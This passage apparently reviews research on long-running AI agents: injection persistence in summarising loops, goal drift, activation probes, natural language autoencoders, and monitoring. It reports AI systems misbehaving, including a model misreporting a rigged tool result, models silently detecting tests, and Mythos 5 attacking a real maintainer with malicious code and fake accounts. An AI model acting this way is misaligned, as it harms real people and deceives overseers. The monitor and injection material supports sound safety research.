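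The high rates after overwriting also show that the paraphrase loop mostly preserves the content it starts with. If the loop drew all texts toward one region, a run restarted from a different text would have ended up where it was heading before, and this almost never happened. Agents that replace their history with a summary have the same weakness. Anything false or malicious that gets into the summary becomes the new starting point, and the agent no longer has the text that contradicted it.

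### An effect that shrank when the runs continued

The stricter measure from the dose table requires the run to end in the same new cluster. Oddly, at high doses with full history, the share of runs meeting it fell from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000, then rose to 41% at 3,000. Taken at face value, a 2,000-token injection was less likely to keep the loop in the new cluster than a 1,500-token or 3,000-token one.

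Kaplanski first tested whether the dip arose because long injections combined several different passages. Repeating a single passage instead produced nearly the same dip. Kaplanski then continued the original runs from step 29 to step 79, keeping the clusters fixed. The dip, measured as how far the share at 2,000 tokens fell below the average of the other two, shrank from 14.3 points to 3.9. The 95% interval at step 79 ran from a dip of 15.8 points to a rise of 6.8, so the effect is no longer clear.

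Part of the original dip occurred because Kaplanski recorded the new cluster too early. A 1,500-token passage is about 6,000 characters long and fills the entire 4,000-character window, so the first reading covered only the passage, not the model's own text. Taking the reading three steps later cut the dip by about half.

The published figures show that the 2,000-token runs largely caught up with the others, although Kaplanski writes that they did not. Their share rose from 31% to 46%, while the share rose only from 51% to 53% at 1,500 tokens and from 40% to 46% at 3,000 tokens. The increase means that some runs had left the new cluster by step 29 and were back in it by step 79. The measure covers only two moments, so a run can count as persistent without having stayed in the same cluster between them.

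### When a cluster counts as an attractor

Kaplanski mainly used k-means, which always returns the number of clusters requested, even if the points form a single uniform cloud. At 400 tokens, 16% of runs met the stricter measure with 12 clusters, and 10% did with four. The figure was 27% with 12 clusters when only the latest output was embedded, and 39.5% with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and determines their number from the data. In a larger set of undisturbed append runs, HDBSCAN found just two clusters, so some of the movement between the 12 may have taken place inside one broad region.

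A cluster can also reflect where a run began. A classifier predicted the final cluster from the tenth step of a paraphrase run with 90% accuracy, but with only 60% accuracy for prompt families it had not been trained on. In the append loop, accuracy fell less, from 80% to 73%.

The names for these behaviors are not yet standard. Tacheny's contractive loop closely resembles the paraphrase loop that Kaplanski calls oscillatory, and Tacheny's exploratory loop resembles the one that Kaplanski calls absorbing. Both labels may fit this last loop, since Kaplanski found that it settles into a template, a summary followed by its opposite, while the content still depends on the starting text. An embedding may reflect either the settled form or the unsettled meaning.

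Calling a cluster an "attractor" is useful only if the term predicts what happens after a disturbance. Disturbed runs should return to the region more often than chance would predict, and the result should not depend on one embedding model or one cut-off. The paraphrase cycles come closest to meeting these criteria, because edit distance can detect them without clustering and they persist through repeated small edits. However, each sentence seems to have its own cycle, so the cycles do not show that different texts converge. The append loop shows little sign of a pull toward the original cluster, since only 13 of 69 displaced runs had returned to it by the end. A theme recurs in the conversations between copies of Claude, but recurrence alone is not evidence of recovery from a disturbance.

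### Goal drift in agents with a task

When an agent has a task, researchers can measure its actions instead of clustering its text. *Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tests for it in a stock-trading simulation. The system prompt set the goal of maximizing profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging the agent to favor the environment. When the whole budget is invested, the drift score is the share of money in stocks that serve the wrong goal.

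Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but seven newer models and variants from 2025 showed almost no drift. In a second test, each newer model took over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted and continued it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode usually seemed to identify the correct goal but had trouble pursuing it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the correct goal.

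The takeover is like an injection in which the disturbance is a whole history. As in the append loop, old text that remains in the context can keep influencing the model, but the new agent also inherited a portfolio. In a related test, most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. Part of the measured drift was therefore stored in the environment, not the text. Giving a model the drifted portfolio with a clean transcript, or the drifted transcript with a clean portfolio, would separate the effects of the portfolio and the text.

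The result also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B failed to recover well after a takeover under pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect this is mainly because the task was simpler, with fewer tools and possible actions. All the takeovers in the main trading test began from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so another history might have had a different effect.

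The goal stayed in the system prompt throughout these experiments, but an agent that shortens its context could drop the goal from later contexts. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) calls this *commitment drift* and distinguishes it from *binding drift*, in which the goal and the object it concerns are both present but the model loses the connection between them. Careless summarizing can cause commitment drift, and a very long context makes binding drift more likely, so shortening the context could reduce binding drift while increasing commitment drift.

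*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that drift builds up from actions that each look reasonable, and trains a second agent to detect and correct it during the run. Kaplanski's results suggest that under bounded memory such a correction could wear off once it drops out of the context, like any other injected text. To test this in a working agent, researchers would have to hold the task and model fixed, vary only the context-update rule, and run undisturbed pairs under each rule to measure its stochastic floor.

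## Explaining what an agent does from its internal activations

An agent's log records every action it took and every result it received. Activations may contain information that the model never writes down, and because the model computes them before it acts, a program could use them to stop an action.

### A web agent that invents page elements

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applied the standard single-pass methods to one common failure. The agent, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked on tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites. At each step the prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of the available actions. The model wrote one short sentence of reasoning and then an action, which it was supposed to copy from the list. Over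 300 episodes of at most ten steps each, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list.

In one task, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. It tried to type into a search box that was not among the available actions, when it could have clicked "Shop". Most invented actions likewise targeted an element, such as Search, Explore or Find, that many websites have but the current page did not. When the researchers converted the vectors of layers 21 to 27 directly into next-token scores, the same generic words scored highest. The model seems to have chosen a plausible strategy without checking it against the page.

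A program can catch this failure without interpretability by looking up each action in the list, and can then ask the model to try again. The lookup labels every action with certainty, which is rarely possible for deception or unfaithful reasoning, so this failure is a good test case.

Aghzal and colleagues argue that agents violate three assumptions behind most single-pass methods:

- **Localizability.** A few components and input positions account for the behavior.
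- **Stationarity.** The computation stays comparable from step to step, so researchers can patch activations between a run and a fixed baseline.
- **Temporal locality.** The model represents a decision at the point where the decision appears in its output.

### A warning before the first word

The researchers tested temporal locality by training linear probes to tell invented actions from valid ones at three positions: the end of the prompt, the start of the selector (the code that identifies the target element) and the start of the name inside the selector. They kept whole episodes together when splitting the data, which left 356 actions for testing.

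At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.80. At the start of the selector, the signal was much stronger, even in layer 0. Little processing has happened by that layer, so the probe was probably relying on the words just before the selector, such as the type of action.

The result at the end of the prompt is more interesting. Aghzal and colleagues conclude from it that the model has already committed to an invented action by that point. But a probe could also reach 0.80 by recognizing situations in which the model often goes wrong, such as a page without a search box. Sampling many rollouts from the same prompt would distinguish these explanations. They all start from the same activations, so if half produced an invented action and half a valid one, those activations could contain only a tendency, not a decision.

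All three positions also lie within a single step of the agent loop. The probes show that the information is present perhaps a few dozen tokens early, but not whether it originated in an earlier step, which is the harder problem for long runs.

### Steering toward valid actions

The researchers next intervened on the model by adding a probe's direction, oriented toward "valid", to the residual stream with strength α. This worked best at layer 17, at the start of the selector. They then tried the same direction on prompts that presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON.

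| Strength α | Invented actions fixed, JSON | Valid actions broken, JSON | Invented actions fixed, numbered list | Valid actions broken, numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | not reported | not reported |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% | not reported | not reported |

If the rates at α = 40 held for all the agent's actions, steering would reduce the share of invented actions from 32.6% to about 9.5%, and about half of the remaining invented actions would be caused by steering. An action counts as "fixed" if it appears on the list, even if it isn't useful. The study does not report whether steering helped the agent complete its tasks.

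The direction fixed 35 of 41 invented actions (85.4%) in the original format and 18 of 31 (58.1%) in the new one. This drop suggests that the direction is partly tied to the format of the prompt, but it is hard to say how closely. With so few cases, the true drop could be anywhere from about 7 to 48 percentage points. The model also had to write its answer in the new format, so the change went beyond the prompt. The direction still fixed more than half the errors in the new format, so it represents more than JSON.

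Probes trained on the original format also lost much of their accuracy on the new one. Linear directions can shift within one conversation, and here the agent's designer could cause a shift by editing the prompt template. Anyone who monitors an agent with probes would need to retest them after every such edit.

### Looking for the responsible components

Steering shows that a direction can change the outcome, but not which parts of the network normally produce the error. To look for these parts, the researchers took valid actions and disturbed one component at a time, multiplying a feed-forward layer's output by ten or adding noise to an attention head. Most disturbances had little effect. A few produced invalid actions, but these looked nothing like the agent's usual mistakes. For example, amplifying layer 15 turned one valid name into "VA R-" followed by a long string of zeros, while natural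 errors were well-formed phrases such as "Search make, model, or keyword".

They also tried more than 40 combinations of components. The best tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output of layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones, which would lower the overall share of invented actions only from 32.6% to about 31.3%.

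Aghzal and colleagues infer that the computation is spread over many components, which may be right, but these results are weak evidence for it. Scaling a component only makes everything it writes larger or smaller, so scaling can fail even when a small circuit is responsible, if that circuit writes the wrong content at a normal strength. The researchers also intervened late, at the start of the name inside the selector. Steering at that position fixed at most 46.3% of invented actions and broke 19.4% of valid ones at the same strength, so part of the gap between 8.9% and 85.4% may come from timing. Repeating the component interventions at the start of the selector would show how much.

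They also looked for interpretable features by applying an existing sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features to the model's last layer. The ten features that differed most between invented and valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. This result covers only one layer and one autoencoder, which was trained on text rather than agent runs. Features from an earlier layer, or from an autoencoder trained on agent transcripts, might work better.

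### Which part of the prompt mattered

The researchers then looked for the part of the input that led to the error. They took cases in which the model began the name with "Search", added noise to one part of the text, and restored clean activations one at a time. Noise in the task description or the start of the selector left the probability of "Search" at about 0.67 to 0.68. Noise in the action list lowered it to 0.33, and restoring a single activation raised it by up to 0.36.

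The drop is evidence that the action list matters, but the list is much longer than the task description, so noise there damages more of the prompt. The recovery adds little evidence because it came from the last of the model's 28 layers, apparently at the position that predicts the word. Restoring the final vector there brings back the original prediction whatever caused it. Restoring single attention or feed-forward outputs recovered at most 0.075.

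Even with a clear result, the researchers would not have known what to change. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" in a question about the landmark's location changes the answer from Paris to Rome. But an action list may contain dozens of entries, and knowing that the list matters is not enough to identify which of its properties leads the model to invent a search box.

The source of a decision also varied between steps. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same name earlier in the episode, so it could copy the name from its history, and corrupting the action list did not change its choice. Deleting one of several copies of a fact causes the same problem in attribution graphs. Agents are especially prone to it because their context-update rules often repeat earlier actions in every prompt.

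### Two runs that separate after one action

Activation patching works best between two prompts that differ in one respect. Invented and valid actions in this data came from different pages, tasks and histories, so the researchers tried to build matched pairs. From the list of available actions, they removed the valid one the agent had chosen, then ran the agent again. It invented an action in 38% of cases but not in the rest, usually because it could choose another listed action.

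At the next step, the two runs chose the same element only 28.1% of the time, and the pages they had reached shared about half their words (a similarity of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1). Agreement on the element stayed between 22% and 28% over the following two steps. Once the runs are on different pages, position 500 may be a menu entry in one prompt and part of an advertisement in the other. Copying an activation between them would then change many things at once and wouldn't test any particular hypothesis.

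Some of this divergence was unavoidable, because removing the chosen action forces the agent to do something else. Some may have come from chance, since live pages change between visits. The study does not report a comparison between undisturbed runs, which would show how much they diverge by chance. The pages also became more alike after the first step, with similarity rising from 0.63 to 0.67.

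Stationarity therefore fails across steps, but patching within a step can still work. In the 38% of cases where the edit produced an invented action, the original and edited prompts share a task, page and history, and differ in one list entry. Researchers could patch activations between these prompts before either agent acts. To follow the effect to later steps, they would need a website they can restore to a saved state, and rollouts from both versions.

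### How far one small model generalizes

The study covers one model with 7 billion parameters and one type of error. The model wrote a single sentence before acting, whereas a current reasoning model may write thousands of tokens. If such a model considered and rejected the search box in its trace, its decision would depend on text written after the prompt, and a probe at the end of the prompt might predict the decision much less accurately. A stronger model might also make this error too rarely to study, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found that even frontier models invented page elements when they could use only a few types of action.

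Aghzal and colleagues argue that robots, coding agents and other tool-using agents pose the same difficulties. Their evidence is published accounts of how such agents fail, not new experiments. The problem of diverging runs should generalize best, because it comes from the environment, not the model. The AUROC of 0.80 and the fix rate of 85% are specific to the model, prompt and error tested. The paper acknowledges that it is still an open question whether the same circuits recur in different types of agent.

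### Predicting whether a tool is needed

Probes can also be used to check whether an agent is about to skip a tool it needs. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes for this on NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset, which contains records of agents working through multi-step tasks. For each decision, they cut the record just before the action, ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B or Google's Gemma 3 27B over the text, and averaged the model's activations over the last 32 tokens. They then used existing sparse autoencoders to turn these averages, taken from several layers at once, into features.

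One probe predicts whether the next step requires a tool, and another predicts whether the tool call carries low, medium or high risk. Looking something up is low risk, creating or writing something is medium, and sending external messages, logging in or running dangerous commands is high. Tatsat and Shater propose comparing these predictions with what the agent is about to do. If the first probe predicts that a tool is needed but the agent hasn't planned a call, the system could pause for review.

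The probe for tool need was more accurate and stable than the risk probe, which depended more on the dataset and the makeup of the risk classes. Probes on the original activations predicted better than probes on the sparse features, but Tatsat and Shater kept the features because an auditor can inspect which ones triggered a warning. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a bank, where both researchers work, if the feature labels are accurate.

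The probes' training labels came from the correct next action in the dataset. Both models read the same records, so at least one was reading about decisions it had not made. A successful probe therefore shows that the text up to that point indicates whether a tool is needed and that the model's activations reflect this, but not that the model would call the tool. Keywords determined the risk labels, so the risk probe may have learned to recognize words associated with logging in or sending email. Comparing the probes with a classifier that reads only the text would show how much the activations add.

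Tatsat and Shater also set the most important features to zero and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. This tests which features the probe uses, but it cannot show that those features affect the language model's decision to call a tool, because the model never runs with the changed features. They state this limit and leave intervening on the model to future work.

### Translating an activation into words

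A probe answers only the question its designer chose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead train a *natural language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in ordinary English. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation vector h in place of a word and writes a description of it, using no more than about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* reads only this description and outputs a vector ĥ. Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the original vector. The measure of success is

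fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. Before any training, a copy of the model wrote nonsense when it received an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This training brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The style of the descriptions therefore came initially from Claude's guesses about language models, and the descriptions still leave out 20% to 40% of the variance.

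The two models could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also edited the descriptions to test causation. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula. They reconstructed a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's activation at that one token. Odd answers became much more common, and adding a random vector had less effect. However, the behavior depended on the size of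 the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one case, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to run code, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

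The log shows the false report but not whether the model ignored the tool's output or processed it and reported a different number anyway. The descriptions suggested that the model had already calculated 491 while reading the question and later relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the question, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 at the tool's output, so the model had represented both endings.

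Words related to deception appeared only in the description of the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. The claim about noticing fits the evidence. The claim about planning is less reliable because it depends on those words being absent from earlier descriptions, which do not include everything in an activation.

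In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model replied. This led the researchers to a cause they could confirm in the training data. In some examples, someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

The audit also measured how often the model was aware of being tested without writing so. For each transcript, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method counted 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and less than 1% from real conversations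 on Claude.ai. In the destructive coding test, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

These rates depend on the number of tokens sampled. If descriptions at different tokens were independent, a rate of 16% per transcript with 50 sampled tokens would require about one description in 290 to mention an evaluation. Sampling 200 tokens would then raise the rate to about 50%. Some descriptions counted because they named the format of a benchmark, but a model can recognize a familiar type of problem without suspecting that someone is testing its honesty.

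The comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than the rates. Steering the model toward or away from the idea of a test moved the measure in the expected direction. Rewriting eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were no larger than the noise.

### Where the descriptions go wrong

The descriptions often contain false details. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source the passage did not mention. Another, for a line of verse about a carrot, quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims did not fall as training continued.

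The researchers could establish this only for claims about the input, because they could check those. The same rules of thumb may not hold for claims about what the model intends. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer a likely motive from the topic of an activation and describe that motive as if the activation contained it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they test by other means.

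The method can also miss thoughts that the model writes down. In a simulated blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but this suspicion showed up less often in the descriptions than in a reading of the transcript. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long response explains part of the gap, but the suspicion was missing even from descriptions of tokens right next to where the model wrote it. The absence of a thought from the descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't have it.

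The computation required also limits the method. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 50,000-token agent run would take 25 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for runs longer than about 10,000 tokens, so analysts of longer runs must choose which parts to examine.

In a more practical test, an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that the researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the aim in only 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders, and in less than 3% with other tools.

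### Investigating an attack on real people

These methods became more pressing in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

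The log shows what the model did, but it is harder to tell whether the model believed its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this for AISI by replaying the situation in a simulated copy. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

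The replays show that the model's answer about harm did not determine its actions. They do not show what the model represented when it acted, because a direct question can prompt it to combine clues it had not combined before. Using an activation from the original run avoids this problem. If the model had represented the maintainer as a real person just before writing that the maintainer was simulated, its justification would look like a pretext. If it had represented the maintainer as simulated all along, the error would look more like a mistaken belief, though a poorly supported one.

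In its own assessment, Anthropic examined what the incident revealed about the model's alignment. Lindsey lists this among the investigations that Anthropic's interpretability team has contributed to. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of the context drove its decision, which Lindsey considers natural questions for interpretability.

Researchers can use activations to answer these questions only if they choose the position carefully. Once the model has written that the maintainer is simulated, its activations will reflect those words whether or not it relies on them, so the informative positions are the ones before that statement. Researchers would also need to test a truth probe in the same kind of scenario, since directions that track truth elsewhere can reverse when a conversation calls for a false answer. Even then, they would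 have to change the representation and sample many continuations to learn whether it influenced the model's choice.

Lindsey writes that interpretability is also needed to catch misaligned behavior as it happens, in training and in deployment. Natural language autoencoders do not yet seem reliable enough to be the main safeguard, because they produced false details and missed suspicions in the published tests. A monitor that blocks actions must rarely make either error, while an investigator can check each suggestion before relying on it.

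### Searching transcripts and reading activations

Most monitoring still works on text. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning. Related tools, such as Transect, organize long transcripts to help people find the relevant parts of a run.

The main advantage of reading text instead of explaining activations is scale. After three incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic looked for more. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a group with internet access, which turned out to include a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2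 million that this flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Describing 50 activations in each flagged transcript would have required about 230 billion tokens of output. It would not have prevented the original oversight either, because the initial search didn't include the missing transcripts.

Text and activations answer different questions about a run:

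| Question | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do, and in how many runs? | Transcripts, tool logs and the state of the environment |
| Would it have acted differently in another situation? | Replays with one part of the context changed |
| Was some information present in the model before it acted? | Probes, or descriptions supported by another method |
| Did that information influence the action? | Changes to the activations, followed by many rollouts |

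Researchers can also search transcripts to find where to read activations. In the rigged arithmetic problem, automated tests of the model's behavior first showed that it was ignoring tool results, and the researchers then examined individual tokens.
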